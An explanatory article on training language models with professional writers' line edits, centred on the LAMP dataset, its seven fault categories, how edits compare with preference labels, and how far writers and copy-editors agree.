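# Professional writers' line edits and critiques as training data for AI prose

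## How models learn from human judgement, and what a line edit adds

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one small piece of text at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers use people's judgements to steer what it writes. Usually, someone reads two answers and picks the better one. Some researchers use a more laborious method, paying professional writers and editors to correct machine-written prose line by line, then training models on the corrections. Each correction, or line edit, changes a particular word, phrase or sentence of the draft. One public collection, LAMP ("Language model Authored, Manually Polished"), holds more than a thousand machine-written paragraphs that professional writers have corrected this way.

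### Training after the first reading

A model is first trained to continue text, using an enormous amount of it. At that point it can continue a bad essay as readily as a good one, and it does not reliably answer requests. Developers then train it to answer them through supervised fine-tuning, in which they take requests paired with example answers and adjust the model's internal numbers to make those answers more probable.

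Fine-tuning of this kind trains the model to imitate its examples, whether or not they are good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers from weaker models, and its average score over eight standard tests fell from 63.9 to 56.1. So the examples have to be good, and good examples are slow to write. Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. This is a large part of why developers came to rely on people's choices between answers. A pairwise preference label records which of two texts a person judged better.

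The labels then train a second model, the reward model, which reads a text and returns a single number, its reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and the right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73, so the model predicts that roughly 73 judges in 100 will pick A. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal rewards give 0.5. Training adjusts the rewards to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. If a judge picks B in this example, training raises B's reward relative to A's.

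The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 9 and 8 predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 1, so comparing two good paragraphs can produce the same preference data as comparing two bad ones.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because training for the score alone can produce bad writing that still scores well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A popular, simpler alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model.

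### Why prose is hard to supervise

In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed both poems and asked which was better. That question has no right answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States, and nobody can test a poem as a programmer tests code. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, also contrast writing with mathematics and programming, and add that labelling prose as good or bad takes expertise that most annotators lack.

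A language model used as a judge can make errors of its own. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a model that compared a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, with a machine-written version. The model chose the machine-written version, praised its emotional depth and called Ernaux's descriptions literal. Its error was to reward prose for stating feelings outright, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

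Length makes matters worse because one preference label covers the whole text, and the machine-written paragraphs in LAMP average 205 words. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) described a single reward for a long text as a sparse signal, and cited earlier findings that people struggle to compare outputs that mix several kinds of fault. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) says that one answer is rarely better in every respect. When four annotators for that paper chose between the same pairs of long answers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The answers were to questions about reviews, news stories and other documents, and there is little reason to expect fiction to be easier to judge.

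A judge who picks a paragraph for its dialogue, in spite of its ending, leaves a record that credits the ending too.

### The case for editing instead of choosing

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, argued for edits because of this weakness. They argued that two sampled texts may differ in many ways and may be equally flawed, but the usual procedure doesn't let the annotator reject both. Some interfaces let annotators record a tie, but that doesn't show whether both texts are good or both are bad.

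Chakrabarty and colleagues draw on *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which describes two problems with training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. First, if the preferred text is longer, warmer and better organised, training may reinforce a difference that had nothing to do with why it was preferred. Second, a preference shows which text is better but not how good either one is. Suppose the preferred texts in a dataset deserve about 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones about 6. A model that already writes at 9 may get worse if training makes the preferred texts more probable. This was a real risk for the model D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues were training, because weaker models had written about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They had a stronger language model revise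 each answer as lightly as possible, so that the two versions would differ mainly where the revision had improved something. Chakrabarty and colleagues hired writers to do the revising instead.

In one example, the instruction asks for an account of meals at Miyako's, a restaurant in the Mission, with the narrator's father and the chef. The machine's draft opens with the "hum of conversation" and the "clinking of chopsticks". In a second text, the narrator parks the car, walks a block and sits at the bar, where the chef greets customers in Japanese. A reader may prefer the second text for its pace, its plainness, the detail about the chef or the absence of chopsticks, but the preference label does not show which.

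A writer who edits the first draft cuts the restaurant noise, which would suit almost any Japanese restaurant, and puts in a fact about these two people, "we have our father-daughter dinner". Later, the writer explains the habit by adding that the two have been coming for two years, since the narrator's mother died. Anyone training a model on these edits can see where the fault is and one way to fix it.

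The example supports one half of the argument better than the other. The text about the parked car is plain and specific, so a preference for it would teach a model something. The claim that drafts tend to share their faults needs separate evidence. The same study provides some, because writers made similar kinds of corrections, in similar proportions, to paragraphs from three companies' 2024 models.

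Choosing between two undesirable outputs can still improve a model, Geng and colleagues found, so Chakrabarty and colleagues put the point too strongly when they write that it does not. In a deliberately simple experiment, Geng and colleagues took a small model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer and used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. Although both kinds had fewer headings than the model's usual answers, the trained model produced 81.1 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone lowered the average to 4.4. When both answers in a pair had three headings, the count barely changed, ending at 6.1.

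A narrower case for edits is still consistent with that last figure. A model learns about a trait from a pair of texts when the two differ in that trait. If both accounts of Miyako's rely equally on stock atmosphere, choosing between them gives a model no reason to drop it. The choice can help if one account relies on it less and the judge notices. A writer who edits a draft creates the difference on purpose, and Geng and colleagues suggest light human edits of weak texts as a source of useful pairs. Their work does not settle how often two unedited drafts differ informatively in style, because headings are easy to count and their larger tests covered matters such as mathematics and general knowledge.

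The 81 headings also point to a risk in training on edits. A preference pair shows which version is preferred, but not how far to take the change. A model that learns only that writers prefer the shorter, plainer version could keep cutting well past the point where a writer would stop.

### Four kinds of feedback

A reader can also mark a span or write a critique, both of which fall between a bare choice and a rewritten sentence. A span is any continuous stretch of text that someone marks or edits. A critique is a written comment on what is wrong or right with a text or span, without any change to the wording. The table applies all four kinds of feedback to the Miyako's draft, using a critique invented for illustration.

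| Feedback | What the person does | What trainers learn | What they must still guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference label | Picks the parked-car text over the draft | Which text this person thought better | Which differences mattered, and whether either text was good |
| Marked span | Highlights the chopsticks as disliked | Where a fault lies | What is wrong with it, and what should replace it |
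| Critique | Writes "this could be any restaurant" | Why the passage fails | Which words would mend it |
| Line edit | Replaces the noise with the father-daughter dinner | Where the fault lies, and one repair | Why the writer objected, and which other repairs would do |

Researchers combine these forms of feedback. The writers who edited LAMP also assigned each edit to a category of fault, such as cliché, which is a critique of one or two words. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to choose between two answers, mark spans in them, and tick reasons for liking or disliking each span. The full task took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only slightly longer than the 419 seconds for the choice alone, presumably because careful reading takes most of the time in both cases. A language model then rewrote the disliked spans. The researchers consider this an advantage over expert editing, which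 takes more concentration and is hard to do in quantity.

Having a model repair the marked spans has a drawback for literary prose, because the repair can be only as good as the model. Chakrabarty and colleagues saw models replace one cliché with another. A marked span identifies what to rewrite, but it does not supply the details that improved the paragraph, the dead mother and the two years of dinners.

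Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that an edit contains three training signals that researchers usually study separately. Trainers can have a model imitate the edited text. They can treat the draft and its edited version, together called an edit pair, as a preference, assuming that the edited version is better. Or they can count the insertions, deletions and substitutions between the two, known as the edit distance, and use the total as a penalty, assuming that worse drafts need more editing.

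A writer may improve a paragraph and still leave it mediocre. A model trained to imitate the edited version then learns to write mediocre prose, though it is still correct to prefer that version to the original. Misra and colleagues describe people who correct an email because they need to send it, but their experiments used simulated users. Hired writers have less at stake in the paragraphs they edit, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge about their own study.

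### What the evidence has to settle

Any use of an edit pair assumes that the edit improved the text. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of clinicians' corrections to machine-drafted medical documents, warns against treating all such corrections as suitable training material. Clinicians can check a medical note against the patient, but a writer who changes a simile has only taste and training to rely on. So it matters whether other writers would have changed the same words, and whether readers prefer the edited version when they don't know which version is which.

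Even if they do, it is still unclear whether edits are a better use of money than ordinary labels. An hour of professional editing would have to teach a model more than the same money spent on choices, and more than a cheap revision by another model. The model would also have to learn the right thing from the edits. A reward model might learn to recognise clichéd imagery, or it might learn that edited paragraphs tend to be shorter, and in either case it would do well on a test made of similar edits.

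The length of the passage also limits what a line edit can fix. A writer editing a 205-word paragraph can remove the chopsticks, but cannot fix a story in which nothing happens. Perhaps the hardest of these questions to answer from edits alone is how much of what readers dislike in machine prose a line edit can fix.

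## How writers' edits are collected and labelled

The prompts for LAMP's machine-written paragraphs came from published writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues picked about 1,200 paragraphs that a reader could follow without the rest of the piece, using fiction from the *New Yorker*, the travel, food and personal-essay sections of the *New York Times*, and an advice column called Dear Sugar. For each paragraph, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one open-ended question that might have produced it, a technique called instruction backtranslation. The researchers discarded questions that were badly formed or too specific.

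Of the 1,057 instructions left, 815 came from *New Yorker* fiction, 110 from travel writing, 83 from food writing, 30 from the advice column and 19 from the personal essays, so LAMP is mostly literary fiction.

Writing a question from a finished paragraph loses much of the paragraph's detail. One *New Yorker* paragraph opens with "The sunset is a red-gold rumpus on the western sky" and goes on to describe a woman who follows a crow into an older part of town. The question that GPT-4o wrote from it asks for a sunset scene with "elements of nature, urban surroundings, and personal observations". It leaves out the crow, so a model answering it has to invent an equally specific detail. Some of the vagueness that writers later corrected may have come from the questions.

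Three models then wrote the drafts, with each question going to one model. GPT-4o wrote 393, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 368 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 296. Under the prompt, the model had to imagine writing for the publication in question and produce 10 to 15 sentences. It also had to be original, avoid "clichés or overused tropes", leave out ornamental language and focus on "nuance, simplicity, and subtext". The drafts are therefore these models' attempts at restrained literary prose, which may differ from what they write without style instructions. LAMP has no drafts written without these instructions, so it can't be used to measure how much they helped.

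If the researchers had stopped there and paired each draft with the published paragraph as the better text, the two would have differed in almost every word. Edits are meant to avoid that problem.

### Eight writers and fifty labels

Before collecting edits in bulk, the researchers had writers come up with names for the faults they found. Eight people who had an MFA or were studying for one each edited 25 drafts in a web application. They highlighted a span, typed a replacement and labelled the fault in their own words. This produced about 1,600 edits and 50 labels. Some labels were standard terms from writing classes, such as "Show don't tell" and "Purple Prose". Others were more informal, such as "Fluff", "Slim down", "Weird Phrasing" and "Cliched image from old westerns".

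Many labels meant much the same thing. For example, one writer used "Show don't tell" and another used "Unnecessary because implied". Two of the researchers separately sorted the labels into groups, then compared their groups and merged them into categories. They kept a category only if it included labels from at least four of the eight writers, which removed about 5% of the labels.

Seven categories met the minimum of four writers. All eight writers had complained about clichés, needless explanation and awkward phrasing, but only four had complained about sentence structure, and the same four about tense. The minimum makes sense for a list that other people will have to use, but it also meant that a fault noticed by only one unusually perceptive writer could not become its own category.

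### The seven categories

The examples in the table are changes that writers made to the drafts.

| Category | What the writer objects to | Draft | Edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliché | A phrase or idea that has lost its force through overuse | "like the lines on a well-worn map" | "like creases in an old pocket map" |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Repetition, or explanation of what a reader can infer | "each bite narrating a history of resilience and hope" | (deleted) |
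| Purple prose | Ornate wording that draws attention to itself and conveys little | "to stir anything beyond the melting pot of their weekly card game" | "to disrupt the routine of their weekly card game" |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on, convoluted or badly connected sentences | "I'm struck by the sense of stillness that pervades the space" | "A sense of stillness pervades the garden-facing room" |
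| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities where a reader needs something to picture | "too tired from long days at work" | "lying like blanched spinach in her IKEA bed" |
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Ill-fitting words, unclear pronouns, too much passive voice | "the sky seemed to hover between dawn and dusk" | "the sky hovered between dawn and dusk" |
| Tense inconsistency | Accidental shifts between past, present and future | "The first snowflakes began to drift down" | "The first snowflakes drifted down" |

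The categories overlap. "Began to drift" and "drifted" are both in the past tense, so the snowflake edit hardly corrects an inconsistency. It looks more like the edit to the sky, which was labelled awkward phrasing. One writer emailed the researchers about that habit and advised using the plain verb, without "seem to", unless the action is really in doubt. Cliché and purple prose also overlap, because a metaphor can be both ornate and worn out. When three writers edited the same drafts, they sometimes picked the same words but labelled them differently, so a trainer can trust the span and the replacement more than the label.

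The edits also vary in how much they change. The corrected map simile is still a map simile, but the spinach edit adds much more. In the draft, Mila is tired from work and ignores a noise in the night. The writer invents a job for Mila, composing emails that go out under someone else's signature, and a chief executive with opinions about Mila's blouse. Writers can fix problems in most categories by cutting or rearranging a sentence, but they usually have to make something up to fix a lack of detail.

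### Where unearned sentiment goes

No category covers sentimentality. Sentiment is unearned when nothing in the scene gives readers a reason to share the feeling. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it*, the researcher Paramveer Dhillon discussed machine imitations of particular authors. He said that when models worked from instructions and a few examples, readers with MFA training disliked the "over-explained emotions, stock metaphors" and a smoothness that "did not feel earned". General readers cared more about clarity and flow, and often liked the machine's writing even when the experts did not.

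Those experts' complaints fit LAMP well, even though the experts were judging imitations of authors. One of LAMP's writers, who also edits for a magazine, told the researchers about "histrionic descriptions", meanings stated outright and a massive amount of cliché.

Passages that explain a character's emotion mostly fall under unnecessary exposition, the category in which the researchers placed the label "Show don't tell". In one draft, a man named Oghi watches his mother-in-law and feels "a subtle sense of unease settle in the pit of his stomach". The writer's edit has him watch her "with heightening unease". This version is shorter, but the narrator still names the feeling instead of describing something a reader could see.

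Stock metaphors for emotion fall under cliché or purple prose. In one draft, a woman named Sarah reaches for the cabinet where her mother kept the coffee, and the realisation that she is alone "settled over her like a heavy blanket". The writer replaces this with "This time, though, she was alone. Her mother would never come back." The edit is labelled as fixing a cliché, but it also states the loss directly, which makes clear why the cabinet matters. In another draft, a mother weeps over lost money, and her sobs leave "a few hopeful echoes". The edited version reads "She cried for unfairness. She cried without relief." This edit is labelled purple prose, although it also removes some of the hope in the passage.

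Consoling endings have no fixed category. When the consolation is a clause at the end of a sentence, writers tend to delete it and label it exposition. The table includes one such clause, in which a dinner of dumplings narrates "resilience and hope". Another, attached to a sentence about people correcting each other's memories, described "a tapestry of resilience and camaraderie". Chakrabarty and colleagues give a longer example from a draft of a personal essay, in which the narrator thinks of some stones and then reflects that "it's the cracks that let the light in". A language model given the writers' edits as examples cut the reflection, again as exposition, and ended on the stones.

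LAMP's corrections to false sentiment are spread across at least three categories, and finding them requires reading the edits in each. The exposition label, for example, covers a great deal besides emotion. One edit with that label changes a description of the Brooklyn-Queens Expressway, which is "a concrete behemoth" that casts long shadows over a desolate landscape in the draft and just casts a long shadow in the edited version.

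A written critique can identify a fault directly. For a later paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write critiques of LAMP paragraphs, using a few critiques by professional writers as models. One critique compares two accounts of a mother's recovery from grief. It describes phrases such as "the resilience of the human spirit" as "forced and sentimental" and favours the plainer version, in which the mother "slowly emerged from her all-consuming grief". The complaint is apt, but it is Claude's guess at the writer's reasons, because LAMP's writers explained their edits only with category labels.

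The smoothness that Dhillon mentioned is even harder to record, because writers have to highlight a span before they can criticize it, and smoothness belongs to a whole paragraph rather than to any particular span.

### Eighteen writers at work

For the main collection, Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 18 writers through the mailing lists of MFA programmes. Three of them had taken part in the first study. The 18 worked for two and a half months in batches of 25 paragraphs. A batch usually took three hours, or about seven minutes a paragraph.

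Each writer first received examples of the seven categories by email. The screen showed the instruction and the machine's draft. The writer selected a span, typed new wording into a pop-up window and chose a category, with "Other" available for anything that did not fit. The researchers set no quota of edits and asked writers only to improve the text as they saw fit. Writers could undo their changes. The software recorded each edit in order, so LAMP preserves the steps as well as the finished paragraph. At the end, the writer scored both the draft and the edited version from 1 to 10.

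The writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, between seven and eight per paragraph, or roughly one for every 27 words. They chose "Other" only ten times, for faults such as repetitive sentence structure and mixed metaphors, and when the researchers asked whether anything was missing from the list, all the writers said it was complete. This is good evidence that the categories cover what writers do to sentences, but weaker evidence that they cover everything writers dislike, because the writers had just learned the seven categories by example and choosing one took less effort than naming a new fault. The pop-up window was also unsuited to recording faults such as a dull premise.

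Five of the 18 writers edited 598 paragraphs, or 57% of the total, while ten edited 25 or fewer each. All 18 were between 26 and 35 years old and had completed, or were still in, American creative writing programmes. LAMP therefore records the taste of a small and fairly similar group, weighted heavily towards a few of its members. The researchers suggest that future collections include writers from other cultures and traditions.

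The researchers adjusted the scores because writers used the scale so differently. One writer's median score for the drafts was 7 and another's was 2. The researchers subtracted each writer's average from that writer's scores, divided by the spread of those scores, and rescaled the results to run from 1 to 10. This corrects for writers who tend to score high or low, but it assumes that every writer received drafts of about the same quality. That assumption is safer for a writer who scored 120 paragraphs than for one who scored 23.

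With this adjustment, the score for one paragraph about waiting in a car during a storm rose from 3.3 before editing to 7.0 after. However, the writers gave the second score to their own edits, and people who have just spent seven minutes improving a paragraph are likely to think they have improved it. In a fairer test from the same study, other writers ranked drafts and edited versions without knowing which was which.

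LAMP originally had 1,057 paragraphs, but in a later paper Chakrabarty and colleagues report 1,282 pairs of drafts and edited versions, of which they used 1,000 for training, 67 for tuning and 215 for testing. Three writers independently edited the same 50 paragraphs, and counting each of those three times would add 100 pairs, which may explain part of the gap of 225. Writers may instead have edited more paragraphs after the first count, since 225 equals nine batches of 25, but that is a guess from the arithmetic. The 8,035 edits and the percentages below come from the original 1,057 paragraphs, while Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their later models on the larger set.

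### What the writers changed

Chakrabarty and colleagues classify 74% of edits as replacements, 18% as deletions and 8% as insertions. They count an edit as a deletion if it adds no characters or makes the text at least 40 characters shorter, and as an insertion if it removes no characters or makes the text at least 40 characters longer. Everything else is a replacement. Rewriting a long sentence at half its length therefore counts as a deletion, even if every word is new.

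Five people did more than half the editing, so the overall percentages partly reflect their habits. Some writers mainly replaced text and others cut more, but none inserted much. The writers' most striking edits added a fact, like the dead mother in the Miyako's paragraph, but they didn't make many of these.

Awkward word choice and phrasing was the most common category, with 28% of the edits, followed by poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and cliché (17%). Purple prose, lack of detail and tense together made up the remaining 17% or so. The largest category is unfortunately also the vaguest, so there is less to learn from its label, which adds little beyond the fact that the writer changed the phrase.

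The 17% for cliché shows that the prompt's clear instruction to avoid clichés did not work very well. Writers still found more than one per paragraph on average.

To see how often edits changed the meaning, the researchers set aside deletions and compared the old and new wording of the remaining 6,468 edits. They used BERTScore, which converts each word into a list of numbers based on its context and measures how closely the two versions match. They counted edits that scored above 0.6 as preserving the meaning, and 70% scored above that threshold.

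Two edits illustrate the distinction. In a draft about quarantine, the writer changed days that "stretched like endless corridors" to days that "blurred into themselves", and the edit scored 0.72. Another draft offered someone "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them", a phrase that could fit any tense family conversation. The writer supplied the unsaid words, "She hadn't told them her boyfriend was black", and that edit scored 0.48.

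The 70% figure is approximate because it depends on a threshold that the researchers chose after looking through 100 edits by hand, and which they describe as fuzzy. The scores cluster around 0.6 and 0.75, and one of these clusters sits on the threshold, so moving it slightly would reclassify many edits. Still, most edits probably reword what the draft had already said, while a substantial minority add something new. A model can learn the rewording from the draft and its correction, but it has more difficulty learning to add something like the sentence about the boyfriend, because nothing in the draft led to it.

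Writers made fewer edits to better drafts, though the relationship was modest. The average number of edits fell from 10.2 for drafts that scored 2 to 2.4 for drafts that scored 10. The correlation between a draft's score and its edit distance in characters was −0.31, which means that score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in edit distance. The amount of editing is a poor guide to how bad any single draft was, since it depends heavily on who did the editing and on whether a few words could fix the fault.

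Awkward phrasing and clichés were rarer in drafts with higher scores, but needless exposition and lack of detail stayed about as common. If later models write cleaner phrases, the latter two categories may make up more of an editor's work.

### Three models with the same habits

The writers did not know which model had written which draft, and the researchers shuffled the order of the drafts. The three models scored about the same. On non-fiction, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 5.2 and Llama 3.1 averaged 5.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. All three scored slightly lower on fiction, at about 4.5. Their drafts also had a similar mix of faults, though GPT-4o produced slightly more purple prose and Llama slightly more needless exposition.

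Chakrabarty and colleagues offer two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. The companies may have trained on the same collection of books, and they may have bought preference labels from the same contractor, whose workers would have rewarded the same kind of prose. The study's design may also have narrowed the differences, since all three models answered the same style of prompt and the same people sorted the models' faults into the same seven categories.

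The resemblance extends to particular phrases. To find them, the researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "a mix of pride and" and "a pang of nostalgia and" both became article, noun, preposition, noun, conjunction. They then took the 50 most common sequences of five to eight words in the machine drafts. Fifteen of these were less common in the published paragraphs the instructions came from.

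Writers edited the "mix of pride and" sequence 54% of the time, sequences like "a constant reminder of his" 40% of the time, and sequences like "the weight of past grievances" 27% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often a writer would have changed any five words chosen at random. That rate may be quite high, because writers made an edit every 27 words and many edits covered a whole clause. Some phrases that fit a suspect pattern are also harmless, such as "breakfast of bread and jam", which the search also found.

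Single words and stock phrases are easier to judge. "Unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the machine drafts. "Weight of", "sense of" and "mix of" were frequent in those drafts and rare or absent in the published paragraphs. All three models also used stock descriptions of thick air, things hanging in the air, and unease in the pit of someone's stomach.

The prompt may have encouraged some of this. A model told to focus on subtext can respond by stating that something went unspoken instead of leaving it unspoken. The published writers had received no such instruction, so the comparison is not quite even.

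This kind of repetition is also hard for a line editor to correct. "A mix of pride and fear" is tolerable in one paragraph but becomes a fault when hundreds of paragraphs contain something like it, and an edit pair records only one paragraph. LAMP's writers did notice the repetition, because they read so many drafts in a row. Some told the researchers that making the same corrections again and again left them feeling robotic. A writer might well have cut a phrase from the hundredth draft after letting it pass in the first, and a trainer couldn't learn why from the edit pair. Even after editing, the description of the quiet room in the table above still includes "a sense of stillness".

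### Other collections

Google had already collected professional writers' views on an AI writing tool. *Authors Face Backlash For Participation In 2022 Google AI Study* (Miller, 2026) reports that thirteen authors took part and have since faced criticism for it. They wrote with Wordcraft, a story-writing tool with a built-in language model, and the study that followed described their perspectives on it. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite that study among those showing that machine prose is hackneyed and full of clichés, and LAMP's writers agreed. Developers can learn from such testimony that something is wrong, but it doesn't provide faulty sentences paired with corrections for training.

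In the first version of the LAMP paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues mention that Meta added edits to the preference data for Llama 3.1, and that Contextual AI took a similar approach in work by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, with a language model making the revisions. Llama 3.1 wrote more than a quarter of LAMP's drafts, and the writers found them no better than the other two models' drafts. Including edits in the training data evidently does not guarantee good literary prose. Much must depend on who makes the edits and what they are trying to fix.

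Several newer collections contain edited machine text but are meant for testing software that detects machine writing. Toloka's *Beemo* has 6,500 texts, including the output of ten openly available models and versions of that output edited by expert annotators. *LLMTrace* (2025) has a smaller set of hand-edited texts, kept small because such editing is expensive. A program, rather than a person, identified the edited parts by aligning each finished text with the original, character by character. That method is cheap and consistent, and it would recover most of LAMP's spans, but not the categories or the order in which a writer made the edits.

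A trainer could easily mistake some collections of edits for professional writers' line edits. In *Triospect* (2026), five people from an annotation company each edited 50 machine-written texts. Three had professional expertise in English and two had a background in computer science. They had to swap in synonyms, alter syntax and reorganise the flow of paragraphs in equal proportion, and to change more than half of each text. Another annotator checked a tenth of the results for fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning.

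Nobody asked those five to improve the writing. A synonym added to meet a quota may be worse than the word it replaces, but a model trained to prefer the edited version would still learn to prefer it. In the finished data, such a change looks the same as one a writer made because they disliked the original word.

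## How far writers agree on what to change

In one LAMP draft, the narrator goes for blood tests over some unexplained weight and describes "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Three writers, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues label W3, W12 and W16, edited the draft separately, and all three objected to the simile. W3 called it a cliché and shortened the phrase to "The numbers stared back". W12 also called it a cliché but replaced it with numbers "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height". W16 called it unnecessary exposition and deleted it.

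The writers agreed that the passage needed work and, almost to the word, on where the problem was. They agreed less on what to call the problem, and not at all on what should replace the faulty wording.

Elsewhere in the draft, the writers didn't even agree on which words to change. W16 left one passage alone, while W3 deleted a clause in it about "an unsettling sense of mystery that gnawed at me" as purple prose. W12 marked that clause and the sentence and a half before it as cliché, and invented a moment in which the narrator sees a woman whispering to a colleague in the hall.

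### Three writers and fifty paragraphs

W3, W12 and W16 edited the same 50 paragraphs. W3 made 9.4 edits per paragraph on average, W16 made 6.3 and W12 made 6.0.

Chakrabarty and colleagues checked whether the three had picked the same words by using span precision, the share of the characters one person marked that another person also marked. If one writer marks 40 characters, another marks 60, and 30 of those characters overlap, precision is 30/40, or 0.75, for the lighter editor and 30/60, or 0.50, for the heavier one. The average is about 0.63. Light editors tend to score well against heavy ones, because a heavy editor marks so much text that the little a light editor marks is likely to overlap with it.

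The average for the three writers was 0.57, so one writer marked, on average, a little over half of what another had marked. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider this moderate agreement, but they don't report what score chance would produce. A writer who marked words at random would score, on average, the share of the paragraph the other writer had marked, so 0.57 is weaker evidence of agreement if the writers marked a lot of text. If the other writer had marked 80 of 205 words, for example, random marking would score 0.39.

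When the category also had to match, precision fell from 0.57 to 0.23. Dividing 0.23 by 0.57 suggests the writers gave the same label to about 40% of the text both had marked. Two people who picked labels at random, in the proportions found across LAMP, would match about 19% of the time. The labels therefore carry some shared meaning, but two writers who object to the same words will name different faults more often than not.

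No comparable figure exists for the replacements. The riddle suggests that it would be low, since a sentence usually has a few faults but can be repaired in many ways.

### Whether a passage needs work

The quality scores are the most direct evidence of how far the writers agree. One writer, a magazine editor, gave a median score of 7, while another, a screenwriter, gave a median of 2. The editor scored 123 paragraphs and the screenwriter 67. They mostly scored different paragraphs, but the order was shuffled, so chance differences in the paragraphs they received can hardly explain a five-point gap.

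Chakrabarty and colleagues normalised the scores, which removes this gap. Suppose the magazine editor averages 7, the screenwriter averages 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1.5. An 8.5 from the editor and a 3.5 from the screenwriter are each one standard deviation above that person's average, so they become the same normalised score.

Normalising makes sense if the screenwriter merely tends to give low scores. If the screenwriter really thinks that nearly all of these drafts are bad, normalising discards that opinion and keeps only the order of the drafts. That is awkward for researchers who had argued that training should account for how good a text is, not just which of two texts is better. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), a study of how professional translators mark errors in machine translations, cites earlier work showing that normalisation can do harm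 in some settings.

Shared rules may help writers agree. The translators in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) were trained in a common scheme for marking errors, and their overall scores stayed within 20% of the average for English-to-German translations and within 30% for Chinese-to-English. The LAMP writers had no such scheme for turning faults into a score.

Experience also seems to affect whether people think a text needs editing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. On average, they changed about 63 fewer characters in machine-written abstracts, but people with doctorates edited those abstracts substantially more. Editors also made lighter changes to abstracts they found readable. A less experienced editor may therefore leave faults in a fluent draft, and the resulting edit pair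 would make it look as if little was wrong with the draft.

### What the fault is called

Some of the disagreement over names comes from the list of seven categories. A phrase can be both worn out and unnecessary, as the riddle shows, but the LAMP software allowed only one category per edit. Awkward phrasing was also the largest and vaguest category in LAMP. Professional translators had trouble with a similar category in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, where one rater used the label "style/awkward" heavily and another barely used it.

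A better list might not solve the problem. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including upvotes, prizes and magazine selections. They trained some models to predict these judgements from the texts, and others to predict them from scores on criteria that a language model could put into words. The stated criteria accounted for at least 85% of the preference in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and for 61% to 85% in creative writing, humour and peer review.

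Some of what many people reward in fiction is apparently hard to put into words. Two writers could dislike a sentence for the same reason but label the problem differently. The evidence for this is indirect because people judged whole texts, and Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the unexplained part of these judgements is tacit knowledge.

### Copy-editors looking for slop

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to mark spans and also give an overall verdict, so the two can be compared. They first asked 19 people who worked in writing, linguistics, philosophy and computing what "slop" meant to them, and reduced the answers to seven faults. They then tried out five copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years of experience, and kept three of them, labelled A1, A2 and A3.

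The texts were news articles and short answers to search queries. Some of the articles were written by human journalists, some by language models, and some by models instructed not to sound like a language model. The copy-editors first decided whether a text was slop, then marked faulty spans and named the faults. All three worked on the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could compare their judgments. They did not rewrite anything, so the study has no evidence about how they would fix the faults.

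The copy-editors hardly agreed in their verdicts. On the news articles, Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was −0.15 for A1 and A2, 0.06 for A2 and A3, and 0.29 for A1 and A3. Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa can look too low when one answer is much rarer than the other, and the copy-editors called only 34% of the articles slop. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42 for the same pairs. These figures imply that each pair gave the same verdict on between half and two-thirds of the articles. Two people who each called a third of the articles slop at random would match on about 55%.

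A1 and A2 agreed less on the verdict than any other pair, but they had the highest span precision, at 0.80 against 0.65 and 0.68 for the other pairs. They could see much the same faults in an article and still disagree about whether those faults were serious enough to condemn it.

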